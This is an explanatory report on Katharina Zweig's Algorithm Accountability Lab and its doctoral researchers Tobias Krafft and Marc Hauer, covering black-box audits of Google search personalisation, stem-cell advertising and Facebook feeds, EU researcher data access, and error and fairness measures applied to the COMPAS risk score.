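# Katharina Zweig's Algorithm Accountability Lab and its research with Tobias Krafft and Marc Hauer

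## What is the Algorithm Accountability Lab, and what does it study?

The Algorithm Accountability Lab is a research group led by the computer scientist Katharina Zweig in the computer science department of RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, a university in south-western Germany. The group studies software that classifies, scores or ranks people, such as programs that rate borrowers, sort job applications or estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its members work on ways to test such software, judge whether its results are good and fair, and regulate it. Zweig did much of this work with two doctoral researchers, Tobias Krafft and Marc Hauer, who both completed their dissertations in 2024.

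### From networks to decisions about people

Zweig trained in biochemistry and bioinformatics at the University of Tübingen and in 2003 began a doctorate there on complex networks. A network consists of nodes and the connections between them, such as people and their friendships or proteins and their interactions. Researchers calculate measures on the network to draw conclusions about the system it represents. Her official profile, the Algorithm Accountability Lab's *Prof. Dr. Katharina Zweig*, traces her later work to her wish to understand why network researchers had about 60 different measures for ranking nodes by importance.

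The network scholar Steve Borgatti had explained that information, influenza and mutual help may all pass through the same circle of acquaintances but spread in different ways, so the person who matters most for one may matter little for another. Each process therefore needs its own measure of importance. Someone who does not know which process is at work can calculate a measure but cannot interpret the result. Zweig asked more generally when a given measure justifies a conclusion about the real world. Her textbook *Network Analysis Literacy* (2016) gives her answer for networks.

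Zweig became a professor in Kaiserslautern in April 2012 and started a group that at first studied many kinds of networks. Its members looked for molecules that inhibit cell growth in a breast cancer, and found that a platform like Facebook can infer a lot about people who never joined it. According to the group's short history of itself, *Research*, Zweig widened her research because of the spread of big data and automated decisions. In 2017 her group, then called the Graph Theory and Complex Network Analysis Group, became the Algorithm Accountability Lab.

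Zweig brought her old question to the new subject. A credit score resembles a measure of importance in a network in that a formula produces a number, and people then treat the number as a fact about someone. The lab's research took longer to change than its name. Of the eight theses in the Algorithm Accountability Lab's *Dissertations*, the first six, the latest from 2023, concern networks and graphs, and only Krafft's and Hauer's deal with automated decisions.

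Zweig had meanwhile designed a degree programme in socioinformatics, the study of software together with the people and institutions around it. The programme gained accreditation in 2013 and was the only one of its kind in Germany. Its textbook, which Zweig wrote with Krafft, Anita Klingel and Enno Park in 2021, teaches students to model a digital technology in its social setting and assess its consequences.

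One of the field's tools is the effect network, a type of diagram. The Algorithm Accountability Lab explains the notation in *Hier finden Sie Ressourcen aus der Gruppe unter CC-BY Lizenz*, a page of reusable diagrams. A solid arrow from one variable to another means that more of the first leads to more of the second; a dotted arrow means that less of the first leads to more of the second. Lines from actors to variables show what each actor wants to increase or decrease. A diagram of credit scoring might include a bank that wants fewer defaults, and an arrow from the bank's reliance on the score to applicants' efforts to improve it. A test of the software alone would miss that effect on applicants. Because the arrows carry no quantities, the diagram can suggest where to look for a problem but not how large it is.

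### Algorithmic decision-making systems

The lab studies what it calls algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, software that classifies, scores or ranks people or things using rules that experts have written or a program has learned from data. Hauer (2024), in *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, also counts predictions and recommendations as decisions, so a system can qualify even when a human makes the final decision.

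His example of a bank shows how the two kinds of rules differ. Suppose the bank knows each past applicant's age, gender and income, and whether it approved the loan. Its staff could write rules themselves, such as a minimum income for a loan of a certain size. Anyone who objects to such a rule on legal or ethical grounds can point to it, and the bank can change it.

Alternatively, the bank could use machine learning, which requires two programs. The first searches the past cases for correlations between the applicants' details and the outcome, and builds a statistical model from them. The second applies that model to new applicants. The past cases serve as the ground truth, meaning data for which the correct answers are treated as known. In Hauer's example, the correct answer is whether the bank approved the loan, not whether the applicant repaid it, so a model that reproduced those answers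 perfectly would repeat the loan officers' decisions, including their mistakes.

Even a very simple learned rule depends on its makers' choices. Hauer describes a classifier that sorts job applicants by years of experience and months without work. Each past applicant is a point on a graph of these two variables, and the learning procedure looks for a line that separates those the firm hired from those it rejected. Often many lines separate them perfectly but can classify the next applicant differently, so the past data alone cannot determine which line is right. One common and sensible method picks the line that lies as far as possible from the nearest points on either side, but somebody still has to choose that method.

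Unlike a line on a graph, most of the systems now in use are too complex for a person to read, and they accept too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Their behaviour also depends on training data that may contain errors or deliberate manipulation. Hauer concludes that regulatory methods which work for rules written by experts run into new difficulties with learned rules. He leaves out software that generates text, images or sound because it raises separate ethical and legal questions.

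### What accountability means

Accountability has several competing definitions. Some technical standards define it as the ability to trace an action to the person or thing that performed it. A bank would meet that standard if its records showed which employee had switched on the scoring software, but a rejected applicant still wouldn't know whether the score was justified.

Hauer therefore adopts the definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published in 2007, and that Maranke Wieringa applied to algorithms in 2020. For Bovens, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a group of customers or a newspaper's readers, and the consequences need not be legal.

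From this definition Hauer draws four conditions:

1. Someone can analyse the system.
2. It is clear which actors have to answer for it.
3. It is clear which forums they have to answer to.
4. Procedures exist through which a forum's judgment leads to consequences for the actors.

Credit scoring could fail on any of them. The applicant may have no way to examine the score. The bank may have bought its software from a firm that trained it on a third company's data, so each can refer complaints to the next. The lab models this problem as a "long chain of responsibilities", which follows a system from design to use. A regulator may lack authority over one of the companies, or may find a fault but have no power to order a correction.

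The conditions also matter for trust, which Hauer, following the philosopher Andreas Kaminski, divides into two kinds. People may trust a system because they have seen evidence that it works, or because somebody they consider reliable has agreed to answer for it. Evidence alone leads to a regress, because people must trust whoever supplied it, and then whoever vouches for the supplier. Accountability can end this regress. An applicant who cannot understand a test report may still rely on a certification body that can, if the certifier and the bank both have something to lose.

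Hauer's chapter on accountability gives the conditions very unequal space, with about 28 pages on the analysis of systems and about two on the consequences for actors. He returns to incentives in a later chapter on regulation, but the imbalance is typical of the group. Computer scientists can devise ways to examine a system, but legislators, courts and companies largely determine whether anything happens afterwards.

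### Two dissertations

Krafft's dissertation, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024), examines whether people can investigate a suspected harm from an ADM system when they see only its inputs and outputs, and whether such an investigation is enough to find the cause. He also wanted people without a computer science degree, such as patient advocates and consumer groups, to be able to do this. He proposed a process model, a sequence of steps that he developed and tried in several studies, including one in which volunteers donated their Google search results. He found limits that refining the method could not remove, and he called for stronger legal rights and better access for investigators. The university accepted the dissertation on 9 October 2024 and published it on 18 November.

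Hauer came to the subject through his work as a software developer. For 15 months from early 2018, he traced customers' problems back to the code. When he read news reports about AI failures, he often thought that somebody should have noticed the fault during quality assurance. He set out to apply the proven routines of ordinary software development to AI, but soon found that words like "fairness" and "accountability" were too vague to build a routine on. He devotes much of his thesis to working out what they could mean in practice.

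*Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, Marc Hauer's thesis, is about how people can develop, use and control AI systems so that their deployment is responsible and trustworthy. An expert group of the European Commission had already named seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including accountability. Hauer thought the group had said what to achieve but hardly anything about how to achieve it. His proposals include assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a claim about a system to evidence. He defended the thesis on 13 December 2024, and it appeared online on 22 September 2025.

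Zweig supervised Krafft and Hauer and wrote many of the underlying papers with them. The main works in the table come from the Algorithm Accountability Lab's list of publications.

| Year | Authors | Work | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Zweig | *Network Analysis Literacy* | Which network measure suits which question? |
| 2019 | Krafft, Gamer, Zweig | *What did you see?* | How far does Google personalise search results? |
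| 2019 | Zweig | *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* (in English: *Awkward Intelligence*) | Where does AI go wrong, and what can the public do about it? |
| 2022 | Krafft, Zweig, König | *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* | Which applications need which rules? |
| 2022 | Hoffmann, Vogt, Hauer, Zweig | *Fairness by awareness?* | Should a system take account of characteristics, such as gender, that the law protects? |
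| 2023 | Hauer, Krafft, Zweig | *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms* | What information and access does accountability require? |
| 2023 | Hauer, Müller-Kress, Leimüller, Zweig | *Using Assurance Cases* | Can a method from safety engineering help to assure fairness? |
| 2024 | Krafft, Hauer, Zweig | *Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems* | Which tests for bias work from outside? |

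### Projects, a watchdog and a company

Two publicly funded projects supported much of this research. One of them, ExamAI, was funded by the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs and led by the German Informatics Society. Its computer scientists, software engineers, lawyers and political scientists looked for suitable ways to test and control AI. They examined eleven use cases involving either cooperation between people and machines in factories or software for recruiting and managing staff.

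The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded GOAL, short for "Governance of and by Algorithms". Its members studied how standards, self-regulation and other instruments could govern ADM systems, and whether algorithms could do some of the governing. According to Hauer, many of GOAL's insights went into a final report that remains undisclosed.

Zweig also worked outside the university. In May 2016 she helped found AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society organisation that scrutinises automated decisions, and she was active in it until March 2018. From 2018 to 2020 she sat on the German parliament's study commission on AI. In February 2019 she founded a company, Trusted AI GmbH, with Winfried Zweig and Krafft. That May, Krafft (2019) listed both the university and the company as his affiliations in *Meinungsforschung zwischen Ethik und Algorithmen* ("Opinion research between ethics and algorithms"),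 a talk on what socioinformatics could offer pollsters. This overlap is relevant to the lab's proposals on regulation because the people who recommended closer scrutiny of AI included the owners of a business in the field.

Krafft and Hauer have both left the Algorithm Accountability Lab, which lists them as former members and gives no new employer for either. Hauer had by then begun working with K. Valerie Carl and Thomas Arnold on a way for companies to assess their own digital responsibility, and they published a joint paper on it in 2024.

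### The lab since 2024

The group has moved towards studying explanations and language models. In the Trademas project, Zweig and the psychologist Anja Achtziger of Zeppelin University study explainable AI, techniques meant to make the output of a learned system understandable to people. According to the project's page, Trademas' *Team*, they want to find out whether these techniques can do what people expect of them. The two previously worked together on ADM systems from 2018 to 2023, with funding from the Volkswagen Foundation.

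One popular technique builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one and that people can read in its place. Readers have to trust that the imitation is faithful, and there is reason for suspicion. In 2024 Zweig and her doctoral student Alexander Wilhelm published a paper on how to hack an approach of this kind.

Lukas Brand, a theologian who joined in January 2024, examines the thesis that thinking and understanding emerge in language models. Darko Obradovic, who came from industry in December 2024, works on explanations for these models. Zweig's interest has shifted towards the border between AI and philosophy, and the title of her popular book, published in autumn 2025, translates as "Does the AI know that it knows nothing?"

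The lab still studies platforms. In 2025 Julian Pelloth, Lena Pölzer and Zweig published a socioinformatic analysis of Community Notes, the fact-checking scheme of the social network X. Users write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. The scheme therefore depends as much on its volunteers' behaviour as on its code. The three researchers argue that it is less effective than X claims.

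## Can outsiders test a system they cannot open?

Hauer's first condition for accountability is that someone can analyse the system. Companies seldom let outsiders read their code or training data, so a journalist, a patients' group or a regulator may have to rely on black-box analysis, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. The studies behind Krafft's dissertation suggest that outsiders can often show that a system produces a harmful result but have much more trouble showing that it does not.

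### The five steps

Krafft, Hauer and Zweig, in *Why do we need to be bots?*, divide a black-box analysis into five steps:

1. Choose a form of access to the system.
2. Collect the data in one place.
3. Clean the data by removing faulty records.
4. Analyse what is left.
5. Present the result.

Errors can enter at every step, but the choice of access restricts all later steps. The lab uses four forms of access, taken from a classification by Christian Sandvig and colleagues.

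| Form of audit | Where the inputs come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping audit | Software sends prepared queries and does not try to look human | The platform may limit or forbid automated queries |
| Sock puppet audit | Software runs fake accounts that imitate people | The platform may detect and ban the accounts |
| Crowdsourced audit | Volunteers enter prepared queries, or let software do so from their browsers | Volunteers may differ from other users |
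| Noninvasive user audit | Volunteers use the system as usual while researchers record its output | Researchers cannot vary the inputs |

### Choosing a test

What a tester can learn also depends on which inputs are visible. The lab distinguishes four kinds of black box:

- **Only the output is visible.** A strange output may come from a fault, or from a strange input that the tester cannot see.
- **Some inputs are visible and others are not.** With a search engine, the tester chooses the search term, but the user's location and past behaviour may also affect the results.
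- **All inputs and outputs are visible.** The tester can change one input at a time and watch what happens.
- **The system is open to inspection but too complex for a person to understand.** The tests for other black boxes work here too, along with some that use the system's internal parts.

Even a tester who sees every input and output may not know which outputs are correct. Software engineers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and a ground truth is one example. Without an oracle, nobody can count a system's errors or compare the error rates of two groups. Decisions about people often lack an oracle. For instance, a bank that rejects a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

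Some tests work without an oracle. In metamorphic testing, the tester states in advance how a change in the input should affect the output. For example, if two job applicants differ only in years of experience and possibly gender, the more experienced one should not get a lower score. Differential testing compares the system with another built for the same task, and people then examine the cases where their outputs differ. It misses any bias both systems share. Adversarial testing searches for a small change in the input that alters the decision. Each query depends on the last answer, so this test is impractical if the company insists on running a fixed set of queries itself.

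Outsiders can test for gender bias by changing only an applicant's gender, but gender is connected to other characteristics. If the data include shoe size, changing gender alone can produce a combination that is rare in real people. A more careful tester also changes the shoe size, but then someone has to decide which characteristics depend on gender, and the result is partly due to that judgment.

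Researchers cannot run most of these tests on a system with hidden inputs, such as a search engine, and have to rely on statistics and individual cases. All the tests can prove that a system is biased but not that it is unbiased, because nobody can try every possible input.

### The 2017 Google data donation

This limit matters for the lab's study of Google during Germany's 2017 election campaign, which found little personalisation. The internet activist Eli Pariser had warned in 2011 of "filter bubbles", in which personalised services show people what suits their existing views until different groups know different facts. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019), in *What did you see?*, name four conditions for a harmful bubble: the service personalises its content, the groups' content hardly overlaps, the content is political and one-sided, and people rarely use other sources. They set out to measure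 the first condition, personalisation.

Six of Germany's state media authorities commissioned the study, and the magazine Spiegel Online helped find volunteers. The researchers used data donation, in which volunteers let software on their own devices send researchers what a platform shows them. The software was a plug-in for Chrome and Firefox, and people installed it 4,384 times. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians and sent the first page of results to a server. According to an earlier, longer report by Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), also called *What did you see?*, the plug-in also recorded the user's approximate location, browser language and Google login status. It did not record anyone's political views.

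The first Firefox version of the plug-in gave all its users the same identification number, so the lab discarded their data when cleaning the dataset. This removed 34% of the URLs donated from Google searches and 41% of those from Google News. The lab also removed records with other faults, such as lists that repeated a single URL, which reduced the remaining Google search records from 4,416,585 to 3,707,302. These came from 1,759 users and made up 315,197 result lists. The analysis covered 27 days before the election, with three search times a day.

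The researchers also excluded the "top stories", the news articles (up to three) that Google placed above the ordinary results. Only some lists had them, and any rule for comparing lists with and without them would have been arbitrary.

### Calculating the overlap

Krafft and colleagues compared pairs of users who searched for the same name at the same time by counting the URLs that appeared in both users' results. They averaged this count over all pairs and subtracted that average from the average length of a result list. They call the difference the space for personalisation. In searches for Angela Merkel, the average list had 9.03 results and the average pair shared 7.05, which leaves just under two.

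The figure was below two for every politician. For the parties it ranged from 2.1 to a high of 4.4, which is slightly above the "at most four" in the article's summary. The CSU, which runs candidates only in Bavaria, had the highest figure.

These differences include regional ones. Google may show everyone in Hamburg a local party branch and everyone in Munich another, without considering anything about the individual. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked first at German-language lists, then at lists from Berlin, the only city with enough data. They went through the 3,793 different URLs in the Berlin lists by hand and took out those about the region. Averaging the article's figures for the individual names gives the following number of results that two users did not share:

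| Result lists | Politicians | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.47 | 3.23 |
| German-language | 0.78 | 2.70 |
| Berlin | 0.71 | 1.89 |
| Berlin, without regional pages | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Nearly all of the drop for politicians comes from leaving out foreign-language lists, while location explains much more of the drop for parties. The last step, removing the regional pages, slightly exaggerates the effect of location because it also shortens the lists, but the unshared part still falls from about 22% of a list to 15%.

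The order of the results was also similar. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for two lists in opposite order to +1 for two in identical order. Most averages were above 0.8 for politicians and 0.7 for parties. Yet in searches for parties, two users saw different URLs in first position 11% of the time and in tenth position 89% of the time. Lists can be similar in order and still differ this much by position, because one extra link near the top pushes everything below it down a place.

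### Did the study rule out filter bubbles?

Krafft and colleagues conclude that Google had "switched off" one of the most important pillars of the filter bubble theory. They have a good argument for part of this, because their measure treats every remaining difference as possible personalisation, even if it came from the user's location or from a page that changed between two searches. The true average personalisation in the ordinary results these volunteers received can therefore only be lower than they measured.

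The conclusion is harder to extend to German voters in general, because the volunteers chose to take part, many presumably after reading about the project in Spiegel Online. The researchers assume that a representative sample would have shown about as much personalisation, but they could not check this. The plug-in fault is probably less serious, because it removed people by browser version and not by their interests or politics.

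The choice of searches matters more. Krafft and colleagues noted in 2018 that a search for a party or politician mainly brings up that party's or politician's own website and social media accounts. Google has little reason to show different people different official websites, but it might have more choice of results for a search about immigration or taxes. The analysis also left out the top stories, where the news appeared.

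Averages can also hide small groups. Suppose 20 of 500 users saw nine results that nobody else saw, and the other 480 all saw the same nine. Those 20 would be in a complete bubble, but the average pair of users would differ in only about 0.7 results, less than the study found for politicians in German-language lists.

The plug-in also added searches to the system it was measuring. Google's public statistics show a clear rise in searches for two of the less prominent politicians, Dietmar Bartsch and Katrin Göring-Eckardt, after the project began. The researchers thought the effect on the results was negligible because the plug-in never clicked on a link, but they could not prove it.

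### Simulated users in the United States

In *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2021), researchers at the University of St. Gallen and the London School of Economics criticised earlier work, including the lab's, for relying on volunteers whose browsing histories were unknown. They instead created 150 simulated users and placed them in 25 American cities. A third regularly visited liberal websites and ran liberal searches, a third did the same with conservative ones, and the rest had no political leaning. All of them also entered the same election-related searches every day for more than three months.

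The American study reports stronger personalisation than the lab's, but the two sets of figures need converting before they can be compared. The American study uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of results that two lists share by the number of different results across both. If two lists of eight share six results, they contain ten different results, and the index is 0.6. For two lists of length L with c results in common, the formula is c / (2L − c).

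The American average was 0.58. The formula gives roughly 0.72 for politicians and 0.46 for parties when applied to the lab's averages, or 0.84 and 0.53 for German-language lists alone. The American figure is based on domains rather than URLs, so two different articles on the New York Times website would count as one shared result. Counting URLs would probably have lowered the figure. American users seem to have seen less similar results than Germans who searched for a politician, but the figures don't show that they saw less similar results than Germans who searched for a party.

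The simulated users let researchers look for causes. Google was more likely to show these users websites they had visited before, even though they were not logged in. Users in Democratic cities received more liberal results than users in Republican cities, mainly because of local websites. The users' own political leaning made no clear difference. The sites that gained from earlier visits were mostly popular and fairly centrist, and sites on the political fringes rarely reached the first page.

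The two studies disagree partly because they define personalisation differently. The lab's 2018 report leaves out websites that a user has already clicked, on the grounds that the user chose them, while the American researchers include them. Both studies find that location matters, and neither finds that Google matches results to a user's ideology. The American evidence on ideology is better because the researchers knew the ideology of every user, but their simulated users behaved unrealistically, always clicking the first ordinary result.

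### Advertisements for unproven stem cell treatments

An outside test is more reliable when it looks for something that should not be there. In September 2019 Google announced that it would ban advertisements for unproven stem cell treatments from 1 October. Private clinics were selling such treatments to people with serious illnesses, and some patients elsewhere had died or suffered severe injuries. Anna Couturier, who worked for the public information project EuroStemCell, had seen these advertisements reach patients searching for help. *Abusive Advertising* (Reber, 2021), a master's thesis that Zweig and Krafft examined, describes how the group hurriedly built a plug-in to find out whether the ban worked.

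The plug-in ran searches such as "stem cell treatment Parkinson's disease" for volunteers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Automated browsers on rented servers ran the same searches for comparison. Reber, Krafft and colleagues analysed the Parkinson's disease part of the study in *Data Donations for Mapping Risk in Google Search of Health Queries* (2020). Between 30 September 2019 and 11 February 2020, 162 participants registered, including 24 of the automated browsers, and 102 sent data. Their 177,756 donations contained 21,188 advertisements from about 285 hosts.

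Advertisements for unproven treatments continued to appear after the ban, and advertisements related to stem cells did not become less common over the five months. Showing that the ban had gaps doesn't require a representative sample, because a single prohibited advertisement is enough. Some of the most frequent advertisers were charities, such as Parkinson's UK, so the total of 21,188 is not a count of violations.

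A more worrying but less certain finding is that patients and carers saw an average of 0.76 advertisements per donation, compared with 0.10 for volunteers in the control groups and 0.05 for the automated browsers. Reber and colleagues suspect that Google's advertising system had already identified vulnerable people as a target. But the groups were small, their browsing histories were unknown, and the averages combine countries with different rules. Advertisements for prescription drugs, for example, appeared only in the United States. Patients and carers also did not receive a larger share of the most problematic advertisements.

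Parkinson's disease usually appears after the age of 60, and the researchers struggled to find enough older patients willing to install a plug-in, even with the help of leading research centres.

The trade continued after the ban. *The Public Health Perils of Search Engine Marketing*, a later article, reports that businesses selling unproven and harmful treatments were buying ad space next to searches such as "stage 4 cancer treatment".

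### The attempt to audit Facebook

The lab got no further than the first of its five steps with Facebook. Viewers of Rhein-Neckar Fernsehen, a private regional television station, had complained that they seemed to get only "Blood & Crime" stories from its Facebook page, although the station also covered local politics and the weather. Krafft and colleagues wanted to know whether Facebook's News Feed was selecting these stories, and whether each click on one led to more.

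The station gave the researchers full access to its page, but Facebook supplied only summary figures that did not show which posts reached which followers. Facebook did not answer a request for wider access through its programming interface, which lets other software retrieve data. Volunteers could not help either, because they could not share the station's posts without also exposing private messages from friends.

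The remaining option was fake accounts, so the researchers set up 30 by hand, each following only the station, and wrote software that logged in daily, scrolled through the feed and saved the posts. By the third day no two accounts had the same selection of posts, although the researchers had set them all up alike. On the fourth day Facebook began banning accounts because the researchers could not supply a telephone number to verify them. After ten days none were left, and the researchers still could not explain the viewers' complaint.

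The researchers accept that platforms have good reasons to ban fake accounts, which can spread propaganda or fraud. But they argue for an exception that would let accredited scientists run such accounts as long as they do not influence other users.

### Legal access for researchers

The experience shaped Krafft's recommendations. *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* calls for stronger rights for the people whose data a system processes, suitable interfaces for investigators, legal certainty for people who do black-box analyses, and continuous monitoring by a watchdog. The call for legal certainty responds to platforms' terms of service, which often forbid automated downloads even of public information.

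European law already meets some of these demands. As *Fulfilling data access obligations* explains, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain a copy of the personal data that a platform processes about them. They can donate this copy to researchers, but researchers still have to find enough volunteers.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further. It applies to very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and offers researchers two routes:

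- **Public data.** Researchers apply directly to the platform. The European Commission (2025) requires them to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and take only what they need.
- **Internal data.** Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which checks whether they qualify and sends the platform a formal request. Ireland's regulator, in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough.

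The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator, said that day that the coordinators would begin to assess the first applications.

Both routes serve research on "systemic risks" to society. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* notes that scholars still debate what this term means, although access to internal data depends on it. The Berlin internet research institute HIIG published a sharper criticism, *Why access rights to platform data for researchers restrict, not promote, academic freedom* (2024). Someone investigating the television station's complaint today could request records of which posts reached which followers, but would have to persuade a regulator that the selection of one local station's news bears on a systemic risk.

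Krafft and colleagues foresaw that official access also has a weakness, because a platform that knows who is inspecting it can treat the inspectors differently, much as cars in the Dieselgate scandal detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Data donations therefore remain useful. They record what ordinary users saw, which researchers can compare with the platform's own data.

Article 40 does not help a rejected borrower or job applicant, because banks' credit scores and employers' recruitment software are not online platforms. Anyone who wants to test these systems from outside must get access another way.

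## How can one tell whether an algorithmic decision is good and fair?

Even with access to a system, people can't judge whether its decisions are good until somebody chooses which errors to count and how much each kind matters. The best-known dispute over this choice concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, calculates a defendant's score from the answers to 137 questions and keeps the formula secret. It then ranks the defendant from 1 to 10 against a reference group of 7,381 offenders. Ranks 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Judges may see the result when they decide whether to release someone before trial or how severe a sentence should be.

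### Counting the errors

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a reoffender is someone whom the police arrested for a new offence, and both medium and high ranks count as predictions of reoffending. This gives four possible outcomes:

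| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high rank | 2,035 true positives | 1,282 false positives |
| Low rank | 1,216 false negatives | 2,681 true negatives |

A quality measure turns such counts into a number for how often, or how badly, a system is wrong. Three common ones give quite different impressions of the same predictions:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all predictions that were correct: (2,035 + 2,681) / 7,214, or 65%.
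- **Precision** is the share of people labelled risky who did reoffend: 2,035 / 3,317, or 61%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of people who did not reoffend but had been labelled risky: 1,282 / 3,963, or 32%.

Accuracy is a poor measure when the predicted event is rare. If 9% of defendants go on to commit a violent crime, software that labels every defendant harmless is 91% accurate but identifies none of the violent offenders.

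Companies that sell risk scores often advertise another measure, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. In a master's thesis on quality measures for crime prediction, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation*, Krafft (2018) objects that judges never have to choose between two such people. They see one defendant at a time and need to know how far they can trust a high score.

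Krafft therefore prefers a form of precision. If k people in the data reoffended, he takes the k people with the highest scores and calculates what share of them reoffended.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 people reoffend and 400 do not. The software ranks 100 of the 400 highest, then all the reoffenders, then the other 300. Each reoffender ranks above 300 of the 400 people who do not reoffend, so the AUC is 0.75, a value that researchers in criminal justice generally accept. Yet nobody among the top 100 reoffends. Krafft says this gap can reach 0.75, but it can be larger when reoffenders are rarer. If 1,000 people do not reoffend, the same arrangement gives an AUC of 0.9.

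He then calculated both measures for COMPAS from ProPublica's data:

| Predicted event | People | Reoffenders | AUC | Precision among the top k | Precision of a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence | 11,777 | 4,262 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Violent offence | 12,526 | 1,085 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The AUC is almost the same in both rows, although four out of five people with the highest violence scores committed no recorded violent crime in the period. COMPAS still did more than twice as well as chance, and high precision is hard for any tool to reach when violent reoffending is so rare. The AUC does not depend on how common reoffending is, so it is useful for comparing tools across populations, but a judge cannot learn from it how likely a high-scoring person is to reoffend. Krafft tested only one tool in one county and could not establish exactly how the sheriff's office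 defined reoffending.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A fairness measure expresses how differently a system treats groups or comparable individuals. ProPublica became famous for comparing the errors that COMPAS made about black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders ranked low) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
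| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high rank. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was unbiased because its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that people wrongly classified as future criminals saw it very differently.

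Both sides could cite correct figures because their standards can be incompatible. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 250 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, the software finds 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of its high-risk labels are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders found (60%) | 300 | 150 |
| High-risk labels (60% of them right) | 500 | 250 |
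| False positives | 200 | 100 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is three times as likely to receive one. If r is the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders the software finds and p its precision, the false positive rate is

r / (1 − r) × s × (1 − p) / p.

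When s and p are the same for both groups, the false positive rate still rises with r. Northpointe could equalise the false positive rates only by letting s or p differ between the groups. If the software still found 150 reoffenders in group B but had a false positive rate of 40%, it would label 300 harmless people high-risk, and its precision there would fall to 33%. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the software produces no false positives.

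In ProPublica's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some conflict was unavoidable. But these rates do not explain the whole gap in false positive rates. COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. Had it flagged 72% in both groups with the same precision as before, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23.5%.

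The rates are also open to question because they depend on arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the ground truth contains the bias the test is meant to detect.

In his dissertation, Hauer describes ProPublica's analysis differently. He writes that the journalists compared the false discovery rate, the share of high-risk labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate, the share of low-risk labels that are wrong. He reports that the first was higher for black defendants and the second for white defendants. ProPublica's own tables show that it compared false positive and false negative rates. For the rates Hauer names, its counts give the opposite pattern, with a false discovery rate of 37% for black and 41% for white defendants, and a false omission rate of 35% for black and 29% for white defendants.

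*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had assembled its two-year dataset incorrectly, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding stands.

### Should the software know a person's gender?

Removing protected attributes, the characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment, does not always prevent discrimination. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's recruiting tool favoured men although it had no information about gender. Hauer recounts that the tool could infer gender from details such as membership of a women's chess club. Removing those details did not solve the problem, because men and women tended to use different phrases and Amazon had trained the tool mainly on men's CVs.

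Maryam Amir Haeri and Zweig, in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification* (2020), found that removing protected attributes can make fair classification harder. Suppose long employment gaps predict poor performance among men, but among women mostly reflect parental leave and don't predict performance. A system given each applicant's gender can learn to treat the gaps differently for men and women. Without that information, it has to apply one rule to everyone and will underrate women who took leave.

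Using gender in this way carries a legal risk, because a rule that explicitly depends on a protected attribute can itself be evidence of direct discrimination. A company can avoid that risk by keeping gender out of the decision and using it only in testing. It still needs the information for testing, because comparing error rates for men and women requires knowing each person's gender.

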